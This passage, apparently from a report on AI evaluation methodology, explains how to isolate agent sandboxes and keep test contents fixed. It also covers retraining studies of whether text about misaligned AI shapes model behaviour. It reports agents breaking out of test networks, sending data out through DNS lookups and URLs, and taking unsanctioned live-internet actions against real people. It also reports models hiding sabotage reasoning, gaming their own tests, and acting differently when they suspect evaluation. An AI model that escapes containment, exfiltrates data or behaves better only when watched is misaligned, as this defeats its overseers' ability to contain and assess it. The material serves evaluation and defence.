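The evaluator also has to check the configuration file. Inspect gives Docker containers no network by default, but a custom configuration file replaces that default. If the file doesn't mention the network, Docker allows outgoing internet connections. An unintended open connection contributed to incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

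Suppose the evaluator runs a high-risk test of whether an unreleased model, with its usual safeguards reduced, can break into a small network of test machines. The model needs a command line and security software, since without them it would fail even if it had the skill to succeed. The evaluator can still leave out search and other tools that run on the model provider's servers.

The other two axes should therefore be as strict as possible. The agent and its targets would run in full virtual machines on dedicated hardware that holds no real credentials. They could contact only one another, and simulated services could replace any websites the task requires. Someone would inspect the final network rules before the run starts, because METR warns that its software does not automatically test for a way out.

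OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, during one of its own tests of hacking ability, models reached the internet from an environment without direct access to it and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The operators had wrongly assumed that the environment was closed. The evaluator therefore also needs monitoring outside the sandbox and a way to stop the run.

### Controlling network access

The simplest network rule is to allow no connections. The test can still run because, as METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains, the harness can send commands and read files through a separate control channel.

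If the task needs a few outside services, the evaluator can put them on an allowlist. The list is hard to enforce because it contains names such as pypi.org, while computers connect to numerical addresses. A permitted name might lead to a private machine inside the evaluator's own network, or to a safe address when the filter checks it and a different one when the agent connects. Looking up a name can also carry information out, since the request reaches the servers responsible for that name. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that an agent had used such lookups to contact an outside chatbot.

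A mediating proxy gives finer control. It is a program outside the sandbox that checks the agent's requests and makes the permitted ones on its behalf. METR's proxy normally allows requests that read from a listed site and blocks those that send files to the site. An agent can copy a project from a code-hosting site such as GitHub, but cannot upload changes. The proxy also logs requests, although METR says the log is best effort and can lose records.

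A proxy only restricts an agent that can't bypass it. AISI once used a proxy to hide its identity from an agent, but the agent connected directly to outside services. The network has to block every other route, which is easiest if the sandbox's only network connection is to the proxy.

Recording everything can slow a system more than isolating it does. METR ran a loop that started one program after another in a lightweight virtual machine. The loop started about 35 programs a second when a network setting required a record of every start, and about 410 without that requirement. The difference disappeared when 64 of these loops ran at once.

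Agents often need to use an account, and an agent that can read a password or access key can send it to someone else. METR therefore keeps the key for accessing the model out of the sandbox. For other services, its proxy can add the credential after a request has left the sandbox. This is unsafe if the service repeats the request in its reply, because the agent would then see the credential, so METR advises adding credentials only to requests for particular pages. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a similar arrangement for programmers, whose login token for Claude stays on the host.

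### How Tracekit Box combines these controls

Tracekit Box, which Ghosh tested in October 2026, puts each job in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. The machine can communicate only through a few channels to the host. Software on the host checks what passes through each channel, and a separate program called a signer makes a decision and adds it to a signed record.

When the agent tries to install a Python package from an allowed site, its request goes to a proxy on the host. The proxy looks up the site's address itself and refuses private addresses, as well as the special address from which cloud computers can often obtain credentials. The signer then decides whether to allow the connection. If it does, the proxy connects to exactly the address it checked and confirms that the encrypted connection names the same site. A request to a site that is not on the allowed list can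 wait up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

The agent sees only a placeholder for each secret, such as an access key. When the agent sends the placeholder to the right site in the right part of a request, the proxy replaces it with the real value. The proxy also removes the value from any reply it can read. At the end of the job, the agent's changes come back as a patch, and the signer must approve every file before any reaches the user's project. If the signer stops responding, the system refuses all further commands and connections.

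All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed, taking 28.5 seconds in total. That time includes downloading the software image, starting the machine and some deliberate waiting. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. Two connections were refused, one of them after being held for approval that nobody gave.

These results show that the controls work in the cases Ghosh tried, but they do not show that an agent cannot escape. Each check was a script that tested one example, and no capable agent has yet tried to get out. Ghosh did not measure start-up time separately, or how much the proxy and the signer slow down a job. This first version also leaves out the standard extra layer of confinement around Firecracker.

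The record covers only what crosses an exit, so an agent could run a hundred commands inside the machine and leave a record of only the one that started them. Ghosh accepts this because an agent with full control of the machine could disable a monitor inside it or feed it false information. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a record since it was signed, but in these tests the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of the system, so another program on that account could have forged a record.

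### Why an allowed service is part of the boundary

Allowing an agent to contact a service also gives it some access to whatever that service can reach. Ghosh gives the example of a site that supplies packages for the Go programming language. When someone requests a package, the site fetches it from the address in the package's name. An agent could therefore put data in the name, and the site would pass it on to a server the agent is not allowed to contact.

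Blocking uploads gives limited protection, because an agent can also send data in the address of an ordinary page request. Encryption makes this harder to notice. Unless the operator turns on full inspection, Ghosh's proxy reads encrypted traffic only for sites that receive a secret. For other sites, it can identify the destination but can't read what the agent sends.

A sandbox's network rules do not apply to tools that run on the model provider's servers. A web search tool, for example, uses the provider's internet connection. METR tells evaluators to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

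The proxy can have flaws of its own. Ghosh fed large numbers of malformed inputs to the parts of Tracekit Box that handle untrusted data and found nine faults, six of them in the proxy. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the sandbox's own log listed the right one, so the log would not have revealed the fault. Ghosh fixed all nine.

Allowing an agent to reach an outside service also affects what researchers can conclude from a test. If the agent can search a live website, it could read anything on the site that day, and someone who repeats the test a month later may unknowingly give it different information. A fixed local copy of the pages the task needs, with no connection to the original site, avoids this problem and removes one route out of the sandbox.

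## Building test environments with known contents

A sandbox with no routes out can still have unknown contents. To compare two models, or one model with and without a certain document, researchers have to keep everything else in the environment the same. Otherwise, a leftover file or a changed web page may explain any difference in behaviour.

### An identical starting state

A controlled test begins from a saved state, usually a container image or a virtual machine snapshot, which fixes the files, databases, accounts and software versions. The test harness makes a fresh copy for every run and discards it afterwards. If it deleted only the files the agent created, a changed setting, a running program or an entry in the agent's long-term memory could remain and cause the next run to succeed.

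Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AgentS4D*, used this design to study how agents handle malicious content during office work. They started from 76 tasks, each with a folder of files and a document to produce, and made 328 test cases by planting one piece of malicious content in each. They put it in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on "skill", the agent's stored memory or a connected tool. For a task that asked for a manual, they planted content in the file in one case, the web page in another and the skill in a third, while keeping the requested manual and the completion check the same.

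Each run had a new container with its own workspace, and local services stood in for the websites, email and messaging that the task needed. All passwords and other secrets were invented. The researchers ran the 328 cases on 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models, for 6,560 runs.

Some attacks work only if the agent remembers something from one step to the next, so its memory has to persist within a run but not between runs. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents real tools to use on inboxes, web pages and virtual bank accounts created for each task. Some of its tasks begin with the agent's memory already corrupted, as if by an attacker, so researchers know what the corruption is and can study its effects without first making an attack succeed.

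AgentS4D's containers could reach the public internet, although no task required it. An agent could therefore read material that was not in the saved state. The secrets were invented, which limited the harm if an agent contacted a real server.

A container image also leaves out some things that affect the result. As Singh and colleagues point out, it does not preserve outside services or the model served at a provider's address. If the provider updates that model, a later run tests a different system. Researchers who add a new model to an old comparison should therefore rerun at least some of the old models alongside it.

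### Recording what the system received and changed

An agent that never opened a malicious page has not resisted it. Zhou and colleagues therefore sorted safe runs by whether the records confirmed that the agent had encountered the planted content. They credited an agent with defending itself only if it recognised the risk and then did something about it.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *AppSci-Bench*, which tests models that build software for a simulated customer. They scripted 40 attempts by the customer to pressure the model into cutting a corner, such as skipping its tests. Nine never happened, and seven came in the customer's last message, so the model could not respond. The models resisted 12 of the remaining 24. Counting the 16 untested attempts as passes would have raised the success rate from 50% to 70%.

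The records should come from outside the agent's control where possible. An email service's list of sent messages is better evidence than the agent's statement that it sent none. In AgentS4D, a program on the host checked such records after each run for signs of unsafe behaviour that the researchers had specified in advance. The agent could not see the rules or the verdict. The program found unsafe behaviour in 4,461 runs (68%). In 97% of those, the agent also completed the requested document, so a test that checked only the document would have missed nearly all the unsafe behaviour. Every case contained an attack, so the 68% is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

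A model's written reasoning can contain information missing from its actions and reports. In sabotage tests, AISI looked for cases where a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. When the earlier history already contained such reasoning and the model continued the sabotage, this mismatch occurred in 65% of cases with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 5% to 8% for two older Claude models. AISI was uncertain about the cause.

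### How answers get into the environment

A model can find an answer during a test even if it never saw the answer in training. Coding benchmarks are especially prone to this because they often reuse bugs that programmers have already fixed. To set up a task, the evaluator copies the project and returns its files to the version before the fix. But Git, which most projects use to track changes, may still hold the later versions in the same folder. An agent can search the recorded changes for a description that matches the bug and copy the fix.

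Deleting the branch that contains the repair may not remove it, since a tag can still point to it and Git keeps unused data for a while. Exporting the old files and starting a new history is safer. This can break some projects, such as Python packages that calculate their version number from Git tags, so the evaluator should confirm that the original tests still run.

If the task requires web search, blocking the pages known to contain the answer leaves copies on other pages. A fixed local collection of pages is safer, but someone has to check it for answers too.

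A grader that runs in the agent's container can also leave its hidden tests or expected outputs there for the next run. Even if each run starts in a fresh container, the agent could leave a program running that waits for the grader's files and then changes the agent's answer. The grader should therefore copy the agent's work into a new environment and score it there.

### Separating the build from the test in AppSci-Bench

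AppSci-Bench makes this separation unusually strict. A model plays a scientist who builds an agent for a business, for example to check supplier invoices. The model interviews a simulated customer, explores the company's data and writes the agent. The benchmark then tests the agent on cases that the model has not seen.

During the build, one container holds the company's data and tools. The builder, the customer and the finished agent each have their own. The handover to the test goes as follows:

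1. The benchmark saves a snapshot of the builder's files and halts its container.
2. It stops the simulated customer and deletes the build environment.
3. It starts a new environment with the evaluation data, under the same network name.
4. It restarts the finished agent, which finds the company's data at the same address as before, and scores it.

The builder's container should stop before the evaluation environment starts, because the builder may have left a program running in the background. If the container were still running, that program could reach the new data at an address it already had.

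The build data normally contain none of the records used in the test cases. For the invoice task, they also contain no examples of several kinds of error, so the builder has to ask the customer about the rules. One exception is the task of answering questions about customer accounts, which uses the same records in both phases. Each answer is calculated from many ordinary records, so Srivastava and colleagues withhold the questions instead.

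The builder receives a shortened task description with only approved fields, so any newly added field stays hidden unless someone approves it. A program then scans this description for signs of private material and stops the run if it finds any. The builder can see its own log files but not the folder they are in, because the name of another file there would reveal that the customer is simulated.

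Before any scored run, the researchers also checked for leaks. A program searched for suspicious phrases in the files available to the builder, the record of the builder's model calls and the event log. It was deliberately oversensitive and produced 348 hits across the seven tasks. People read each hit in context and judged that none was a real leak. For instance, the program had flagged "ground truth", a phrase agents used for test cases they had invented.

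This result is reassuring about the 348 hits, but a phrase search would miss an answer that contained none of the phrases. The order of the handover is better evidence, because the builder cannot read an environment that does not yet exist. Neither measure covers what the builder learned in training. Three of the tasks reuse published questions, so another check before the scored runs looks for signs that the builder recognises the original benchmark.

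Hiding the evaluation is worthwhile because a builder that could see it could tune its agent to it. In 13 builds, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly revised its agent to do better on tests it had written itself. Scores on those tests rose by 16.9 percentage points on average, while scores on the hidden evaluation rose by only 3.2.

### How much a sandbox result can support

A clean environment still supports only certain conclusions. Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox as

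S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Here E and B have different meanings from those in the earlier formulas for counterfactual effects. For an agent that performs tasks on private copies of websites, the eight components might be:

| Component | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The model and its harness |
| E | Model of the environment | Copies of a shop and a forum, with invented users |
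| B | Boundary | The container and its network rules |
| C | What the experimenter can vary | Tasks, page contents and faults |
| M | Measurement | Logs of tool calls and changes to the sites |
| I | Means of intervention | An approval step and a way to stop the run |
| A | Preserved evidence | The starting snapshot, software versions and full records |
| R | Remaining risk | Attacks that nobody tested |

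Listing a test environment's components makes it easier to see what is missing. Two tests might use the same websites and tasks, but if researchers save the starting snapshot for only one, nobody can repeat the other exactly.

Suppose a company wants to conclude that an agent is safe to deploy. Call this claim D. The company first lists Rel(D), the kinds of evidence that D cannot do without. It then grades each kind d as absent, weak, moderate or strong, which gives e(d). Unclear evidence counts as absent. The strength of the claim can be no greater than

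L(D) = the lowest e(d) among all d in Rel(D).

In one example from Singh and colleagues, an agent does well on WebArena, which provides copies of websites, and ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools, and someone concludes that it can safely use real accounts. With a fixed set of tasks and complete records, the evidence is strong on observability (what the agent did) and reproducibility (whether others could repeat the test). If the tests included no malicious web pages and no irreversible actions, the evidence is weak on resistance to attack and on whether the results carry over to real consequences. Nobody has tested whether the permission system would contain an agent with access to real accounts, so that evidence is absent. Because the lowest grade is absent, the claim has no support.

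Adding 10,000 more tasks of the same kind would not change this, and neither would a thorough set of attacks, even if it raised that grade to strong. If the company then tested the permission system and obtained moderate evidence, the limit would rise only to weak, because the evidence about real consequences would still be weak. The existing tests do support the narrower claim that the agent completed the recorded tasks with the tools it had.

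The rule helps keep reviewers from accepting a large number of tests in place of a missing kind of test. It does not give a probability that the agent is safe, and Singh and colleagues say that strong grades on every item would not prove the claim. Leaving an inconvenient item off the list can raise the limit but never lower it, so reviewers should examine the choice of items as closely as the grades.

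### Isolation and realism in AISI's July 2026 tests

A test environment with known contents differs from the one in which people will use the system, and making it more realistic can make it less safe. AISI had to weigh realism against safety in July 2026, when it tested the hacking ability of seven models on two cyber ranges, networks of test machines that imitate those of real organisations. Shivam explains in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could find and use their own tools, as a real attacker would. It also switched off the providers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do without them. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

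AISI ran the tests 122 times. It reported that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knew of no resulting harm.

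AISI had left the connection open on purpose, so no agent had to break out of its sandbox. About 8% of runs were affected, but this is weak evidence of what would happen in ordinary use, because the filters were off and nearly all the actions came from one model.

In its technical report, AISI acknowledges that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet, and that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

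The internet access was broader than its purpose required. Agents that need to find and download tools could use a local copy of public software, or a read-only proxy like METR's. Either would have preserved most of the realism that AISI wanted while blocking most contact with outsiders. The evaluator would learn less about whether an agent can set up its own accounts and servers, but simulated services can test part of that. Live access is easier to justify when a closed test has already shown what the agent tends to do, and when someone is watching and can stop the run.

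A simulation can also fail by giving an agent a reason to think that nothing it does is real. Anthropic describes four earlier incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A more convincing simulation would not have helped, because the real internet would have looked to Claude like part of the test.

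### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. It threatens a test's validity if the model behaves differently as a result. Let q be the share of test runs that the model takes to be tests. Then

measured rate of harm = q × rate when it believes it is in a test + (1 − q) × rate when it believes the situation is real.

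Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 2% of the runs it takes to be tests and 20% of those it takes to be real. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate of harmful behaviour is 11%. For a newer model with the same tendencies that recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 3.8%. The newer model looks much safer, but if it never mistakes real use for a test, it will behave harmfully in real use just as often as the older one.

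Needham, Edkins and colleagues directly measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for chance. Models and people both identified tests of agents more easily than tests in ordinary chat. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task, or act on it if it does.

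Agents can also investigate the environment they run in. AISI (2026) reported in April that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent could use any of these clues to work out that it is in a test, even if every website and message in the task is convincing.

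Recognition also makes it hard to interpret an improvement from one model to the next. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with an earlier Mythos model. Better training could explain the drop, but so could the newer model recognising tests more often. Suppose both models act harmfully in 80% of the runs they take to be real, and never when they suspect a test. If the earlier model never suspected a test and the newer one did in five runs out of eight, the rate would fall from 80% to 30% with no change in either model's tendencies. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the better behaviour of newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

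A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, since harm to an invented person may seem not to matter. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI could not establish how far the agent in its July tests believed its scenario was fictional. iTnews quotes one agent reasoning that a public website was probably real, although the agent still seems to have concluded that the people it found there were part of the exercise. A test can therefore overstate or understate the harm a model would do.

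### Raising agents in a simbox

Most attempts to reduce evaluation awareness try to make a test look real. Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* instead proposes raising agents that lack the knowledge to recognise a test. They would learn from the beginning inside a simulated world, or "simbox", that contains no computers and no record of our world. An agent that had never heard of software would have little reason to suspect that it was software, and it would have learned nothing about its developers or their computers.

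Researchers could then watch how the agents treat one another, including when some gain power over others. They would change the design or the way the agents learn, and repeat the experiment until a version reliably produced altruistic agents. Because the aim is to find a good design, the agents raised in the simulation would not have to leave it.

The proposal does not fit how developers now build their most capable models. They pretrain them on human writing, which is full of computers, experiments and stories about artificial minds. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed a fairly narrow technical subject, whereas a simbox would have to exclude most of modern life. Models such as talkie, which was trained on text from before 1931, come closer to that but are much weaker and still know a great deal about the real world. A model that learned everything inside a simulation would avoid the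 problem, but the simulation would need to be rich enough to produce general intelligence, and nobody has shown how to build one.

Withholding the idea of a computer may also not be enough. People imagined gods who watched and judged them long before anyone built a computer, and an agent might behave well because it held a similar belief. A capable agent could notice that distant objects lack detail or that the same events keep recurring. More intelligent agents would need more consistent worlds, so the simulation would be hardest to build for the agents that researchers most need to test.

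The most serious objection is that the deployed system would differ from the one tested. A useful AI system has to know about the real world, so developers would have to train another agent of the same design on real information, or teach the original agent what it had missed. An agent that was kind in a village might behave differently once it learned that it could copy itself or that people could switch it off. By the rule of Singh and colleagues, a claim about the deployed system would be no stronger than the evidence that good behaviour survives this change, and the simbox cannot provide that evidence by itself.

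A simbox could still help rule out designs. If agents of one design regularly abused power in a world where they had no reason to suspect a test, developers would have good grounds to reject that design before training a version that knew more.

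## Finding causes in training data by retraining

The most direct way to measure the counterfactual effect of a body of text is to train matched models with and without it and compare their behaviour. Models trained on the same data form one arm of the experiment.

### What the arms must share

Removing a tenth of the training documents, for example, means the model trains on fewer tokens and reaches later documents at an earlier step. The models being compared may also start from different random parameters. Any of these differences could affect behaviour too, so researchers try to match the token count, the order of the remaining documents, the starting parameters and the post-training.

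To match the token count, researchers put other text in place of what they remove, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiment then measures

effect = B(K + X) − B(K + R)

where B is the behaviour, K is the text that both arms keep, X is the text under study and R is its replacement. If R repeats documents from K, the model trains on some of them twice. If R is new text, it can have effects of its own.

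Another approach is to leave the gap unfilled and remove the same amount of text from a control arm. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this to study how small language models learn grammar. For each sentence the researchers removed from the main arm, they removed a random sentence of the same length, with similarly common words, from the control arm. Both models started from the same parameters and received the remaining sentences in the same order, and the researchers tested them after the same number of passes through the data. The control arm shows how much of the change comes from simply having less text.

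### Four models with different text about AI

Many people write about AI systems that deceive their developers or try to gain power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such writing makes a model more likely to behave that way when it acts as an AI assistant, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each had 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a later phase with longer and higher-quality documents. Midtraining also included multiple-choice questions, to make the models familiar with the format of the test. The arms differed as follows:

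- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary text. Its pretraining came from the earlier *Deep Ignorance* project.
- The filtered model trained without the documents that a word list had flagged, which made up 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Repeated documents from the rest of the collection filled the gap.
- The misalignment-upsampled model trained on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and take the misaligned option.
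- The alignment-upsampled model received the same amount of synthetic text, but in its documents the AI systems take the aligned option.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

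Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and 1,503 from textbook material. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions, with thousands for each one. The researchers wrote none for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether an effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover. The last two columns of the table give results after post-training, first without standing instructions and then with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

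| Arm | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, post-trained | Article questions, post-trained and instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment-upsampled | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Alignment-upsampled | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Before post-training, the documents about misaligned AI raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51% on the article questions but had no effect on the textbook questions. The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which appeared on both sets of questions.

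The two upsampled arms give the clearest comparison because both models trained on similar amounts of synthetic text about the same situations. The 42-point gap between them must therefore come mostly from how the AI systems in the documents behave, not from the extra text about AI. The breadth of the effect is less clear. In a side experiment, fictional stories about virtuous AI systems worked much less well, and Tice and colleagues suggest that the main documents may have worked better because they resembled the test.

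Adding documents shows only what extra text can do to a model. The evidence that text already on the web makes ordinary models worse comes from the filtered arm.

### What the word list removed

The word list flagged any document that contained certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer" (the standard design for language models). It also flagged documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills". Tice and colleagues designed the list to remove less than 10% of the training data, but accepted many false alarms so that it would catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people.

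The filter removed a lot of neutral technical writing because "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most common triggers. It also flagged a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking but included a guest's brief speculation about war between humans and another intelligent species. A search for "transformer" can also flag an article about the electricity grid.

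The drop from 45% to 31% therefore has several possible explanations. The filtered model was trained on fewer stories about dangerous AI, but also on less text about AI of any kind, less about software and military affairs, and more repeated text. The experiment did not include two comparison models that would help to separate these explanations, one trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed and one with only the stories about dangerous AI removed.

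The unfiltered model also favoured one answer position more than any other model did. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. Favouring one position therefore pulls a model's score towards 50%, which could explain part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. It probably does not explain all of the gap, because most prompts produced only a moderate bias. Knowing nothing about AI would not by itself explain the filtered model's better score, because guessing would also have given it a score near 50%.

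### What survives post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which fine-tuned them on 2.15 million conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The alignment-upsampled model kept most of its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The filtered model's advantage shrank from 14 percentage points to about 6 with the instruction and about 4 without it.

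The effect of the misalignment documents reversed, and the model trained on them ended up with a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered model (27% against 35% without the instruction). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to suppress. But timing seems to matter, because when they added misalignment documents only during midtraining, the rate rose to 67% before post-training and was still 45% afterwards.

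This midtraining comparison is better matched than the main one because both models continued from the same pretrained model. It more strongly supports the claim that documents about misaligned AI can make a model worse. But the reversal in the main experiment means nobody can predict the final effect of such documents from their content alone.

Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions left the rates about the same. But fine-tuning on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports made all four models, including the alignment-upsampled one, misaligned in many other situations.

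### Telling an effect from seed noise

Tice and colleagues trained one model per arm and asked it the same question in eight ways. The error bars on their results therefore show how much a model's answers vary between prompts, but not how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training with a new random seed.

Suppose a researcher trains three models with a body of text and three without it, using six unrelated seeds. The misalignment rates are 45%, 49% and 41% with the text, and 39%, 44% and 37% without it. The averages are 45% and 40%, so the text seems to add 5 points. The variances within the arms are 16 and 13, and the standard error of the difference is

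√(16/3 + 13/3) ≈ 3.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 14 points. Even if the text had no effect, a gap of at least 5 points in either direction would appear about 18% of the time, so chance could easily explain the result.

The same numbers would be much more convincing if the researcher had planned the runs as pairs, as Dai and colleagues did, with the two runs in each pair sharing starting parameters and data order. The gaps within the pairs would be 6, 5 and 4 points, and their mean would have a standard error of only about 0.6. That standard error would be meaningless if the researcher had instead paired six unrelated runs afterwards.

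Nobody knows how much the misalignment rates that Tice and colleagues measured would vary between seeds. If the standard deviation were about 4 points, as in the example, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The rise from 45% to 51% would then be unremarkable, but the fall from 45% to 9% would still stand out. Tice and colleagues cite other work that found training to be surprisingly stable across seeds, but that stability may not extend to every test. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) took models that differed only in their seeds and tested them on words they had never seen. The standard deviation ranged from about 1 point on one grammar test to more than 5 on another.

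Seed noise can also be mistaken for a side effect of the text. The post-trained alignment-upsampled model scored 74% on an easy science test, compared with 85% for the unfiltered model. Adding the synthetic documents had reshuffled the rest of the training data, which may have contributed to the drop. One run per arm is not enough to tell whether the documents themselves caused it.

### Learning grammar without direct examples

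A model can learn a behaviour even when every example of it has been removed from the training data. Linguists have studied this by removing a grammatical construction and testing whether a model trained on the remaining data still learns it. Grammar suits this method because a program can find most examples of a construction, and linguists know which other constructions resemble it.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a collection of about 100 million tokens. They removed them, added other sentences to restore the token count, and trained three models with different seeds. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase higher than all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days".

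Models trained on the full collection passed 70% of the items, and models trained without the examples still passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips. Picking one of the five versions at random would give 20%, which is also far below 47%.

Misra and Mahowald tested whether the models had learned from examples the search had missed. They put 300 examples of an ungrammatical word order into the training data, more than they thought the search could have missed. These made almost no difference to how well the models learned that order, so a few hundred missed examples probably don't explain the result.

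The models seem to have learned the construction from indirect evidence, which is text that does not contain it but is informative about it. For example, "a few days" also puts "a" before a plural noun, and "6 months is a long time" treats a plural amount as singular. When Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like these as well as the direct examples, the models assigned the correct phrase a much lower probability. Removing a larger amount of random text had a smaller effect.

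Patil and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion after applying the method to 15 grammatical phenomena. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the effect of such filtering on models' grammatical judgements as quite low, and cites this as evidence that models generalise from related text.

Dai and colleagues looked for the indirect evidence behind the same 15 phenomena. They used an estimate of each sentence's influence to choose 60,000 sentences that their filters had not flagged as direct examples. Removing these lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 points more across the phenomena than removing the matched random sentences. One of the chosen sentences, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," apparently helped models choose between "themselves" and "itself" in more complicated sentences. The filters may have missed some direct examples, since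 nobody checked a sample of the chosen sentences by hand.

Oba and colleagues found much weaker generalisation. They added sentences containing invented words to a training collection of 16 million words, then tested whether models trained on it used those words correctly. For example, a model might see an invented name in "is painting herself" and have to choose between "has devoted herself" and "has devoted himself". Even with up to 100 exposures, models learned from sentences with the same structure but different wording for only about half of the seven grammatical phenomena tested. When the structure also differed, they mostly failed.

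These results conflict less than they seem to. Misra and Mahowald tested whether a model could learn a pattern from thousands of related phrases, while Oba and colleagues tested whether it could work out the properties of a single new word from a few dozen sentences. Oba and colleagues also used small models trained on much less text.

Larger experiments give some reason to doubt the earlier success. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with certain constructions either kept or filtered out. One test covered words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. People say "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". The model trained on the full data was correct 86% of the time, but the model trained on filtered data was correct only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. At the two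 largest training sizes, filtering brought accuracy to chance or below for three of the four phenomena. However, each result comes from a single run, and the "anymore" test had only 100 pairs of sentences.

The same problem applies to removing text about AI. A model that has never read about a deceptive AI has still read about many deceptive people. If it deceives its users, the stories about AI may not have been necessary for that behaviour, but its training data could still be the cause.

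### Sources that can replace one another

Two different sources can hide each other's effects, just as near-copies of a document can. Suppose two manuals each explain how to open a certain kind of safe, and either one is enough for the model to learn the method. The model will lack this ability only if both manuals are removed from the training data.

Misra and Mahowald found a partial case of this. Removing the related phrases had a large effect when the direct examples were also missing, but usually a much smaller effect when those examples were present. Each kind of text could partly replace the other.

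*Alignment Pretraining* shows a similar pattern. Filtering lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points when the training data had no added documents, but by only 5 points when it included the documents about aligned AI. The effect of removing text about AI therefore depends on what else is in the training data.

To measure how two sources interact, researchers need four arms: both sources, each source alone, and neither. Covering every combination of ten sources would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arms. It is more practical to remove every suspected source at once. If the behaviour disappears, researchers can add the sources back one at a time to find which are sufficient to produce it. If it remains, they need to look for other sources, including indirect evidence.

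Removing many sources at once can also hide changes that partly offset each other. Sindlinger and colleagues tested a Wikipedia-trained model on 3,221 facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, and it knew about 660. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each known fact, along with some that mentioned only one, and trained another model. The second model didn't know 261 of those facts but knew about 160 that the first didn't, so accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. The researchers think some gains came from removing competing answers. Without "Warsaw" in the training data, a model may be more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital. Some of the gains and losses may also be noise, because the two models trained on their data in different orders.

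### Cost and the step to larger models

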